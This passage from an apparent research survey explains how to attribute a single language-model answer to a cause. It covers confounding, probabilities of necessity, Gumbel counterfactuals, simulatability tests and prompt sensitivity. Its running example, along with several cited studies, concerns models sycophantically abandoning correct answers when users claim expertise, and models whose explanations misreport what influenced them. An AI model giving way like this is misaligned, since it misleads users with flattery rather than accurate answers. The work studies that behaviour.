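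### Confounding

The users in the example decided for themselves whether to claim expertise. Suppose the model takes no account of such claims, and only the difficulty of the question matters. It abandons 84% of its correct answers to hard questions and 4% of those to easy ones. Self-declared experts ask hard questions 70% of the time, and other users 7.5% of the time. The model will then give way to self-declared experts in

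0.7 × 0.84 + 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.60

of cases, and to other users in

0.075 × 0.84 + 0.925 × 0.04 = 0.10

These are the rates in the example, but the claim doesn't influence any answer. Difficulty is a confounder, a factor that affects the outcome and tends to accompany the supposed cause. A held-out test would not reveal the confounding, because new conversations with the same kinds of users would show the same pattern.

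The researcher can avoid the problem by adding the claim herself. She inserts "I am an expert" into a random half of the objections for the same 1,000 questions. Each half will then contain about the same share of hard questions, and the model will give way in about 30% of the conversations in both. This is easy with scripted rebuttals. But in records of real conversations the claim wasn't added at random, so a regularity found there may come from some other difference between the conversations, such as how hard the questions were.

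### Average and individual effects

Suppose instead that the randomised test still gives 60% and 10%. The average effect of the claim is then 50 percentage points. On a single prompt x, the individual effect is

effect(x) = P(gives way | x with the claim) − P(gives way | x without the claim)

and the average effect is the mean of the individual effects over all prompts.

An average effect of 50 percentage points is compatible with very different effects on individual prompts. The claim might raise the probability of giving way from 10% to 60% on every prompt. Or it might raise it from 0% to 75% on four prompts out of five and lower it from 50% to 0% on the fifth, perhaps because a technical objection leads the model to work through the physics again. Both cases give the same overall rates, since 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60 with the claim and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 without it. If the claim added 40 points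 on half the prompts and subtracted 40 on the other half, the average effect would be zero, and a researcher who looked only at the average would report that claims of expertise make no difference.

With *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) made it possible to measure both quantities on the same texts. They started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and paid crowdworkers to rewrite them, changing one aspect of the visit (food, service, ambiance or noise) and keeping everything else the same. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". The rewrites brought the collection to 15,089 texts. Five people then labelled each text, and in 99% of the edits a majority agreed that the aspect had changed as intended.

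Abraham and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to predict a review's star rating. The individual effect of an edit is the difference between BERT's outputs for the edited and the original review. On average, changing the description of the food from bad to good raised BERT's prediction by 1.90 stars and the ratings people gave by 1.84. The same change for service raised them by 1.42 and 0.98, so BERT gave service more weight than people did. The effect also depended on what the edit put in place of the original passage. When it removed any mention of the bad food instead of making the food good, the prediction rose by only 1.00 star on average. Likewise, deleting "I am a physicist" is a different test from replacing it with "I know nothing about physics".

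They then compared methods for predicting individual effects without access to the edited review. One method subtracts the average prediction for reviews that rate the food as bad from the average for reviews that rate it as good, then applies the difference to every review. It thus applies a general regularity to individual cases. It did worse than simple matching, which finds another real review with the same four aspect labels that the edited one would have, and uses the model's output for that review. Matching did best or tied for best on every measure, even against methods that use the model's internals. One of those methods, which removes a concept from the model's internal numbers, tied with matching on the direction of the effects.

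*CEBaB* concerns models that output a score. *LIBERTy* (2026) extends the approach by comparing explanations of large language models using structural counterfactuals, which are altered texts derived from an explicit causal model of how the original text was produced. It also describes the main lesson of *CEBaB* as being that popular methods performed poorly compared with matching.

### Choosing the reference class

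Matching worked because it took more facts about the review into account. Hempel's rule about using the narrowest class, known as the requirement of maximal specificity, asks for something similar. Stated exactly, it applies when an explanation places a case in class F, where the outcome has probability r. If our knowledge implies that the case also belongs to a narrower class within F, it must also imply the probability of the outcome in that narrower class, and this must again be r. (He makes an exception for classes whose probability follows from mathematics alone. Among conversations in which the model gave way, for instance, the probability of giving way is trivially 1.)

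The requirement rules out the explanation in the confounded version of the example. The question about boiling water is easy, and the model gives way on easy questions with a probability of 4% when a self-declared expert objects, so anyone who knows this may not use the 60% figure. The probability is also 4% for easy questions in general, so the description can leave out the claim of expertise. But a researcher who had never considered difficulty could use the 60% figure and still satisfy the requirement.

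There is always another fact that might matter about a patient or voter, but with a language model, the search for a narrower class ends at the exact prompt. If the settings are fixed, the probability of an answer depends only on the prompt's text, apart from small numerical differences between computers. Yet even if a researcher finds that the model gives way to a user who claims to be a physicist in exactly 60% of runs, she has not found the cause, because that figure reflects the whole prompt. To attribute any of it to the claim, she needs a comparison with a prompt that lacks it.

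### The probability that the claim was necessary

Suppose the user claimed expertise and the model gave way. How likely is it that the model would have kept its answer without the claim? Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that dates from 2000, call this the probability of necessity. In their notation, x means that the feature was present and y that the outcome occurred, while x′ and y′ mean the opposite:

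PN = P(y would not have occurred under x′ | x and y occurred)

Nobody can observe the same conversation both with and without the claim, so frequencies alone don't determine PN. They do limit it. Imagine 100 conversations, each of which would have one definite outcome with the claim and one without it:

| Type of conversation | With the claim | Without the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Always | Gives way | Gives way |
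| Only with | Gives way | Keeps answer |
| Only without | Keeps answer | Gives way |
| Never | Keeps answer | Keeps answer |

If the model gives way in 60 of them with the claim, "always" and "only with" add up to 60. If it gives way in 10 without the claim, "always" and "only without" add up to 10. So "always" can be anything from 0 to 10, and "only with" from 50 to 60. PN is the share of "only with" among the 60, so it is between 50/60 (83%) and 100%.

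Now suppose the model gives way in 50 conversations without the claim. "Always" can be at most 50. It must also be at least 10, because 60 and 50 add up to 110, which is 10 more than the number of conversations. "Only with" is then between 10 and 50, and PN is between 17% and 83%. An average effect of 10 points could therefore mean that the claim was probably necessary for a given answer, or that it probably was not.

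In general, if a is the rate of the outcome with the feature and b the rate without it,

max(0, a − b) / a ≤ PN ≤ min(a, 1 − b) / a

These limits hold if there is no confounding, for example because the researcher assigned the claim at random. If the claim also never prevents the model from giving way, an assumption Tian and Pearl call monotonicity, there are no "only without" conversations and PN equals the lower limit, 1 − b/a. They mention that courts have often held a defendant responsible when exposure to some hazard more than doubled the risk of harm. Without confounding, this standard is cautious, because PN must exceed 50% when the risk more than doubles, with or without monotonicity.

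Confounding can make these limits badly wrong, but combining the observed conversations with a randomised test can correct them. In the version of the example in which only difficulty matters, the 1,000 conversations alone suggest a PN of at least 83%. According to the randomised test, the model would give way in 300 conversations out of 1,000 if nobody claimed expertise. Users who made no claim account for 60 of these, so the other 240 must come from the 400 users who did. Without their claims, the model would have given way to these 400 users just as often as it actually did, and would have kept its answer in the remaining 160 conversations. So at most 160 of the 240 answers it actually abandoned can have depended on the claim. PN therefore lies between 0% and 67%, and under monotonicity it is 0%.

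The correction can also raise PN. Tian and Pearl invent an example in which 1.6% of patients given a drug in a randomised trial die, compared with 1.4% of those not given it. On these figures alone, the drug would seem to be responsible for about one in eight deaths among its users. But when patients choose for themselves, half take the drug, and 0.2% of users and 2.8% of non-users die. The deaths among non-users therefore amount to 1.4% of all patients, which is the share who would die if nobody took the drug. So every user who died would have survived without it, and PN is 100%.

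For a patient who has so far avoided the drug and survived, the combined data only put the risk of starting it between 0.2% and 3.1%. Neither 0.2% nor 1.6% can be used as his risk, because his choice and his survival place him in a group that neither study examined. His risk is a probability of sufficiency, the chance that adding a feature would produce an outcome that did not occur without it. In the randomised version of the expertise example, this probability is between 56% and 67%, well below the probability of necessity. Tian and Pearl connect necessity with the single event and sufficiency with a general tendency, and they think a good explanation has to take both into account.

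More information about a case narrows the limits, as Kuroki (2012) showed in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*. The unfavourable case, with rates of 60% and 50%, could arise if half the questions were easy and the claim raised the rate on these from 10% to 30%, while the rate on hard questions was 90% with or without the claim. PN would then be between 67% and 100% for an abandoned answer to an easy question, and between 0% and 11% for one to a hard question. For all abandoned answers together, the range would narrow from 17%–83% to 17%–33%. The question about boiling water is easy, so the claim was probably necessary for that reply, even though it was unnecessary for most abandoned answers. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) also tightens the limits, using partial knowledge of the causal structure.

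### Running the prompt again without the feature

A researcher can run the same prompt with and without a feature as often as she likes, so she can measure the feature's effect on that prompt directly, without assumptions about other prompts. A doctor can't do this with a treatment, because he can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) did so on a large scale. Their program runs a target model 30 times on each of 4,714 prompts, most of them from real conversations. Another language model, the investigator, looks through the answers for unexpected behaviour and suggests causes. It then tests these suggestions by editing the prompt, usually in 10 to 15 ways. After each edit, the target model produces another 30 answers, and a classifier answers the same yes-or-no question about each one.

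In 26 of 30 explanations of a script containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`, Gemma 3 27B said that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a number from 2 to 9. The actual range is 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the parameters a and b and changed nothing else, only 1 answer in 30 contained the mistake. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also produced it, but neutral names did not. The regularity "Gemma makes mistakes when it explains code" might have predicted a wrong answer, but nobody could have learned from it that the parameter names caused the mistake.

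This method depends on edits that change only one thing. Karvonen and colleagues had a judge model flag edits that changed more than one, and had a separate agent redo each edit from a short description. About 90% of the edits passed each check. The researchers also excluded behaviours without a stable cause, such as a story whose heroine changes from Sarah to Anna after trivial changes to the prompt. Their collection therefore overrepresents answers with a clear cause, and the share of all answers that have one is unknown. More capable models yielded fewer such answers.

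### Holding the randomness fixed

Suppose we rerun the physicist's prompt many times, and the model gives way 60% of the time with the claim and 10% of the time without it. For this one prompt, the claim clearly made the model more likely to give way. But we still don't know whether the model would have given way without the claim on the particular run that produced the apology.

The limits on PN assume that each case has a definite outcome in both conditions. Tian and Pearl point out that this assumption fails when chance is intrinsic and has no memory, as in quantum mechanics. A language model samples its tokens using computer-generated random numbers, so "the same run without the claim" can have a definite meaning, but only once someone specifies how to reuse those numbers.

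Suppose a single token decides whether the model apologises, and the software draws a random number u between 0 and 1. With the claim, it chooses the apology if u is below 0.6. Three ways of defining the run without the claim all have the correct overall rate of 10%:

| Rule for the run without the claim | Chance that the model would have kept its answer |
|---|---|
| Reuse u, and apologise if it is below 0.1 | 83% |
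| Draw a new random number | 90% |
| Reuse u, and apologise if it is above 0.9 | 100% |

In the first row, the model apologised, so u must have been below 0.6. It would also have apologised without the claim only if u was below 0.1, and the chance of that is one in six. In the last row, no value of u leads to an apology in both conditions. All three rules fit the data from repeated runs equally well, so running the prompt more often cannot show which is correct.

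Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, adopt a particular rule. They distinguish an intervention, which changes something and generates a new text, from a counterfactual, which is the text that would have appeared in place of an observed one. To define the second, they use the Gumbel-max trick, another way of drawing a token from the model's probabilities:

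token = the i with the largest value of log p_i + g_i, where g_i = −log(−log u_i)

Each u_i is a separate random number between 0 and 1. This method chooses token i with probability p_i, as ordinary sampling does, but the randomness is now in the noise values g_i, separate from the model's probabilities. A researcher can save these values and reuse them with a changed prompt. If nobody saved them, an algorithm called hindsight Gumbel sampling can draw noise values that would have produced the observed text.

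The trick has a property called counterfactual stability. In an example from *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024), a model chooses token A when A has a probability of 0.6 and B has 0.4. If a change to the prompt raises A's probability to 0.7 and lowers B's to 0.3, the same noise must again select A. With only two options, this property gives the same result as the first row of the table, an 83% probability that the claim was necessary for the apology.

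Stability is a reasonable requirement, but it is a convention unless the software actually used this procedure. It also becomes harder to interpret in long answers. After the first token that differs, the model computes its next probabilities from a different text, so noise that originally helped select the word "sorry" may be applied in the middle of an unrelated sentence. The method is still useful for producing texts that resemble the original. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), for example, applies it to student writing and uses the recovered noise to control how closely a new text resembles a reference.

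The choice of rule matters less when the individual effect is large. For the mistake about `randomNum`, the rates of 26 in 30 and 1 in 30 put PN between 96% and 100% under any rule, ignoring the sampling error from having only 30 answers.

### Predicting answers to altered prompts

If the model gave way because the user claimed to be a physicist, someone who knows this should be able to predict what happens when the user claims to be a baker. This suggests a test that runs in the opposite direction, from an explanation of one answer to the answers on related prompts. Counterfactual simulatability is the extent to which the explanation helps with such predictions. Researchers usually measure it in two phases:

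1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers alter the question and record the model's new answer.
3. In the first phase, a predictor sees the original question, the original answer and the altered question, and predicts the new answer.
4. In the second phase, it sees the explanation as well and predicts again.

The predictor can be a person or another language model. The gain is its accuracy in the second phase minus its accuracy in the first. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the gain by the largest possible improvement:

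normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor improves from 80% to 84%, for instance, the explanation has removed a fifth of its errors.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most of the questions described a person and asked for a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon resign. The two questions in each pair came from the same real dataset and differed in at most two features. Averaged over five predictor models, explanations improved prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. A model's own explanations helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger.

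After reading 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors made a wrong prediction. In one scenario, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on this question, which makes a sampling accident less likely. But Mayne and colleagues ran each question only once, so some apparent contradictions may be due to chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises this objection to tests of explanations in general.

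The size of the gain depends on the predictor and on how researchers alter the questions. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge. Language models wrote some of the alterations, and others followed a fixed rule, such as changing "Do all birds fly?" to "Do some birds fly?". Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge model but by only 15 for a stronger one, which had predicted more answers correctly without them. They also helped the human participants, who predicted a "robot's" answers on 50 questions with seven alterations each.

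In a second study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth compared different kinds of explanation. Three small models answered questions about a passage from Wikipedia, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passage. There were 1,204 pairs of questions. The table shows the gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points:

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
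|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence in the passage | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| That sentence and its most influential token | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Justification written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Influential text, reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential token | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

The large difference here may not carry over to other tasks, because on the yes-or-no questions, justifications written after the answer were as useful as reasoning written before it. A large gain also doesn't mean that the predictor has learned something about the particular model. When GPT-5 mini was given Llama's reasoning but had to predict the other two models' answers, the average gain was still 18.2 points, about three quarters of the gain for Llama itself. Much of the reasoning evidently conveyed information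 about the passage, which helps to predict the answers of any competent reader.

### Simulators that bypass the explanation

A predictor may not need the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, using text classifiers, such as models that sort biographies by profession. A language model, called the simulator, had to predict how a classifier would label new texts. Some simulators received general descriptions of what the classifier had learned, so the test is directly relevant to applying a general regularity to a single output.

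The classifier had mislabelled half of the test texts, so a simulator that always gave the right label would score 50%. On several datasets, simulators that knew only the task and the class names scored above 70%. They must therefore have made the same mistake as the classifier on at least 40% of the texts it had mislabelled, without any information about the classifier. Adding explanations changed few predictions and raised scores only slightly. In a test with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the concept for "dentist" with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another used "Scholarship" and "Professor". The average score was 71.2% with either description.

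Earlier researchers had tried to force simulators to use the explanations by renaming the classes "Class_1", "Class_2" and so on. Poché and colleagues showed that this creates another shortcut. They wrote an explanation that gave only the original name of each class, and it outperformed every genuine explanation method. Subtracting the score simulators get without an explanation, as in the two-phase protocol, does not fix this, because the leaked names count as part of the gain. Poché and colleagues recommend including this kind of explanation as a baseline and using more cases in which the classifier is wrong, since those reveal more about the classifier itself.

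A simulator that predicts a model's answers can be right simply by solving the task itself. In one part of *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) guarded against this by keeping only altered questions on which the simulator and the model disagreed about the correct answer. They then trained gpt-oss-120b to write reasoning that helps a simulator predict the model's other answers. On these questions, the training improved the simulator's accuracy by only about 2 percentage points.

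Hase and Potts had much more success with planted cues, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X". The simulator read the reasoning and predicted whether the model's answer would change without the cue. The score was the geometric mean of how often the simulator recognised a cue that had mattered and how often it correctly dismissed one that hadn't. Training raised this score by about 35 points, but the improvement did not extend to cues that argue against an answer instead of for it. The model had apparently learned how to report one kind of influence rather than how to explain its answers in general.

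Karvonen and colleagues set a harder test, because the causes of the behaviours they studied were not known in advance. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation with Gemma 3 27B and estimated the probability that a given edit would change the rate of some behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. It made these estimates for 1,294 edits, with and without three tools that translate a model's internal numbers into words or labelled features. None of the tools improved its predictions. In the main comparison, AUC fell by 0.005 to 0.012, and none of the differences was statistically distinguishable from zero. The tools usually identified both the feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever a causal link between them. One tool explicitly described such a link for only 0.6% of the edits that made a difference.

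Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour. Qwen3-8B improved greatly, to about the level of Opus reading the same conversations. But Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same data, predicted Qwen's behaviour equally well. This is hard to reconcile with the advantage Mayne and colleagues found for a model's own explanations, although their models had received no such training and wrote explanations in words. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write explanations too, weak predictors became more accurate with the explanations but strong ones became less accurate, because the explanations' confident, specific claims about what an edit would do were often wrong.

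## Stability across wording, context and task

If the researcher in the invented example wrote all her objections from one template, such as "I am an expert, and the opposite is true", her 60% measures how the model responds to that wording. Held-out prompts from the same template can't show whether the rate would be similar with other wordings. The physicist used his own words in the middle of a conversation. To explain the model's answer to him by its deference to experts, she has to know that the regularity also holds for his wording and context.

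Researchers check this by changing something that ought to make no difference and measuring the behaviour again. They have mostly studied four changes:

| Change | Example | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Wording or format | The user writes "I'm a physicist by profession" instead of "I am a physicist" | Range or standard deviation of the rate across versions; share of questions with the same result in every version |
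| Answer options | The options appear in reverse order, or include "no preference" | Share of answers that change; shift in the average answer |
| Conversation or persona | The objection comes after other messages, or the model has instructions to play a role | Difference between the results with and without the added text |
| Questionnaire to task | The model rates its own deference to experts, then faces an expert's objection | Correlation between its ratings and its behaviour |

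### Wording and format

An influential early measurement comes from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They wrote a grammar, a set of rules that generates equivalent layouts for the same task. A prompt with the labels "Passage:" and "Answer:" can have them in capitals, for example, or with a dash in place of the colon. For a set of formats p_i, a dataset D and a measure m such as accuracy, they defined

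spread = max_i m(p_i, D) − min_i m(p_i, D)

With ten random formats for each of 53 tasks, the median spread in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points. The largest spread was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. The effect persisted in larger models, with more worked examples in the prompt, and after training to follow instructions. Formats that suited one model often didn't suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the result would reverse in a different format, also by at least two points.

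Wording can matter as much as layout. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites work by Cao and colleagues in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 45 points higher with the best prompt than with the worst.

Part of this sensitivity came from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks. Many earlier studies scored answers by fixed rules, such as comparing the probabilities of the option letters, which can mark a correct answer wrong if the model gives it in another form. Under such a rule, Gemma 2's accuracy on school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

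Hua and colleagues conclude that models are more robust than earlier work had suggested, and their evidence for this is good when it comes to average accuracy. But they also had people check the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates, and only 73% of the questions were always answered correctly or always answered incorrectly. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 52%. On the remaining questions, whether the model was right depended on the template. The averages barely moved because gains on some questions offset losses on others. A model could therefore get about 80% of the questions right under every template and still get a particular question wrong because of the template.

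Newer models are still sensitive, though less so to paraphrase than to typing errors. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested two leading commercial models of 2025 and six open ones on multiple-choice questions, with changes that left the correct answer the same. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy five of the models lost under the worst change of each kind, averaged over six benchmarks:

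| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Extra characters around the prompt | Added phrases or personas | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

A language model wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suspect that it may have made the questions easier by standardising their language. Letting Claude reason step by step reduced its average loss under three kinds of word-level change only slightly, from 2.8 points to 2.4.

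Romanou and colleagues tested how much wording matters for single questions. They split the variance in correctness as Wang had done, but used different versions of a question instead of repeated answers to one prompt. Differences between versions of the same question made up about half of the total variance for most of the open models, and more than a quarter for Claude and GPT-5. They treat this share as an upper limit on the effect of wording because they ran each version only once, so it also includes any variation from random sampling.

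A behavioural tendency may be steadier than accuracy, which is what all these figures measure. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) studies how often models attend first to a person or animal when an object is also at risk. In one prompt, rain starts to fall on an unframed watercolour and on a healthy dog in a waterproof coat. Across 262 matched prompts and four models, paraphrasing produced no statistically reliable change in how often the models put the living subject first. However, two judges had to approve every paraphrase, and the paper limits its claim to rewrites of the kind it tested.

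### Answer options and the dispute over stable values

Researchers usually study a model's values by making it choose between options. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Utility Engineering* and found what they regard as coherent value systems in large models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer.

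Mazeika and colleagues then tried to fit all of a model's choices with a single scale. They gave each outcome x a utility, a number for how much the model values it, which varies around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ converts a distance on the scale into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

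This scale fitted larger models better. Larger models also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. If a model chose between each pair at random, a quarter of all triples would form a cycle. For the largest models, the rate was below 1%. The scale also predicted some answers to open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

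Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between saving different numbers of lives in different countries, and calculated from its choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that this result depended on forcing a choice. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives from the same 11 countries. On a scale without a neutral option, it favoured some countries over others, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. When the scale included "no preference", GPT-4o chose that option for every pair.

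Khan and colleagues think the answers depend largely on how the question is asked. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model may deny such preferences when asked directly, and they argue that its pattern of choices reveals values that its direct answers do not. The neutral answers do not settle the disagreement, because a model could have a slight preference and still choose "no preference" whenever that option is available. Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates. A better test would be whether the ranking predicts what the model does without a list of options. The result on open questions supports Mazeika and colleagues on this point, but a model's preferences about paintings could carry over to new settings even if its ranking of nationalities did not.

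Both findings can help explain a single answer if they are stated with the conditions under which they were observed. GPT-4o's leaning toward one country may help explain why it picked "A" when it had to choose an option, but that leaning would poorly predict the model's answer on a scale with a neutral point.

The order of the options raises a similar difficulty. Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and combined the results, so that a habit of choosing the first option wouldn't look like a preference. But suppose a model chooses x 95% of the time when x comes first and 45% of the time when it comes second. The combined rate of 70% suggests a fairly clear preference for x, but the model's chance of choosing x on a single prompt is 50 percentage points higher when x comes first.

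Khan and colleagues measured how question format affects the answers of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three other models to 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average answers of people in different countries had a standard deviation of 0.114. The changes in format often shifted a model's answers by more than that. A model that seems to lean toward one country's views in one version of the survey could easily seem to lean toward another country's in a different version.

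### Role and persona

Khan and colleagues also looked for values in a hiring task. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in pairs of contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, with 100 pairs for each of six cultural dimensions. The models then rated the letters as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. The role significantly affected the ratings for individualism, long-term orientation and avoidance of uncertainty, but not for the other three dimensions. Asking for reasons before the rating also affected three dimensions, but not the same three. Its effect on long-term orientation was the largest in the experiment.

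A persona can fail in the opposite way, by leaving behaviour unchanged when it should change. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) instructed models to be agreeable. Their agreeableness scores on a personality questionnaire rose sharply, but their sycophancy in a separate test hardly changed (effect 0.03, p = 0.67). Someone who had seen only the questionnaire scores would have expected the persona to make the model more likely to give way to the physicist.

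### From questionnaire to task

Han and colleagues first tested whether questionnaire scores predict behaviour without a persona. They gave 12 models standard questionnaires on personality and self-control, followed by tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, a model gives its view on a moral dilemma, then sees the dilemma again with a user's contrary opinion. The questionnaire scores were fairly stable in models trained to follow instructions. But only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction found in people, compared with 50% expected by chance.

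The second figure measures resemblance to people, and a model could reliably show the opposite pattern. But three quarters of the links were not significant, so the questionnaires were little help in predicting what a model would do.

One possible reason is that the questionnaires and the tasks were too different. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) makes them more alike by turning each questionnaire statement into scenarios that call for the same disposition, but the self-reports of 25 models on four traits still predicted their behaviour poorly. Blandfort and Pawar likewise got only weak predictions from scenarios generated to resemble the real evaluations. The tasks may also have measured the traits poorly. According to *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), researchers often use behavioural tests without independent evidence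 that the tests measure the intended trait, and some of these tests closely resemble questionnaires.

Several members of Han's team then looked for conditions under which self-reports do predict behaviour. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that broad personality traits predict specific behaviour only weakly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. A person's stated intention to do a specific thing predicts that behaviour better, with a correlation of about 0.47. The team therefore replaced trait statements such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious" with statements of intention such as "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully".

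The study covered 11 models and four tasks. For each model and task, it compared self-reports with behaviour over about 54 runs, which differed in settings such as temperature and in the approach that the questionnaire described, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains. At first, the questionnaire and the task came in the same conversation, and the average correlations between self-reports and behaviour were 0.67 for honesty, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.22 for risk-taking. On the same tasks, the broad traits that best predicted behaviour had correlations of 0.06 to 0.07, which were indistinguishable from zero.

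On the fourth task, a test of implicit bias, the correlation was −0.59. Models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias gave more stereotyped answers. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same reversal. The average correlation is 0.25 across all four tasks and 0.40 without this one. The correlation also varied widely between models, from 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

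A self-report in the same conversation may influence the behaviour it is supposed to predict. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models asked to evaluate an approach tended to adopt it without being told to. When they moved the questionnaire to a separate conversation, the correlation between self-report and behaviour held for implicit bias and honesty but fell sharply for sycophancy. The models' sycophancy was also inconsistent from one conversation to the other. Personas made the self-reports more consistent between conversations, but the behaviour still did not match them.

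The physicist had not given the model a questionnaire before he objected. On this evidence, a self-report from another conversation would have done little to predict whether the model would give way to him.

### One number behind many answers

A model's answers can also be consistent with one another in a way that no self-description captures. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked whether a single number, z, can predict a model's answers to many different prompts about the same case. They interpret z as the model's degree of belief that something is true.

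They used three kinds of case: patients who may have chronic kidney disease, players who may be the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and social-science experiments in which one of two conditions may have produced the higher average. For each kind there were 500 cases, and nine models answered 16 prompts about each case. Three of the prompts asked how likely the statement was, and one asked for a decision without giving a criterion. The other 12 asked for a decision in three framings, with four versions of each:

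- **Threshold.** Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
- **Bet.** Accept or decline a bet that wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.
- **Costs.** Decide whether to screen, if missing a real case is 4 times as bad as screening a healthy patient.

For someone who wants the best average result, these three versions are the same problem. If p is the probability of disease and the bet wins r points, accepting it pays on average when

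p × r − (1 − p) > 0, that is, when p > 1 / (r + 1)

With r = 4, the threshold is 20%. The other versions used r = 2, 9 and 19, with thresholds of 33.3%, 10% and 5%.

Smolin and Wilder assume that the model becomes more likely to act as z rises. For decision prompt j, their formula is

logit P(act) = α_j + β_j × logit(z), with β_j > 0

where logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A large β_j means that the model switches abruptly from declining to acting at some value of z, and α_j helps to set where that happens. When a prompt asks for a numerical probability, they assume that the model's reports average out at z, so z is on the scale of a probability. The test has three steps:

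1. Estimate α_j, β_j and the other parameters from a training set of cases.
2. For a new case, infer z from the model's answers to some of the prompts.
3. Use z to predict its answers to the rest.

If a model's answers were mostly unrelated to one another, no single value of the hidden number z could predict them all. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of answers correctly 80% to 95% of the time and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variance. Weaker models were much less predictable. Adding a second hidden number, or replacing the formula with a more flexible curve, did not detectably improve the predictions.

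So far, each decision prompt had its own α_j and β_j, estimated from answers to that same prompt. To find out whether the regularity extends to new framings, Smolin and Wilder replaced these with two numbers for all the prompts that state a criterion:

logit P(act) = α + β × [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

Here τ is the threshold that the prompt implies. With invented values of α = 0, β = 3 and z = 0.2, the model should act 92% of the time at a threshold of 10%, half the time at 20%, and 11% of the time at 33.3%, whether the prompt describes a bet or a medical decision.

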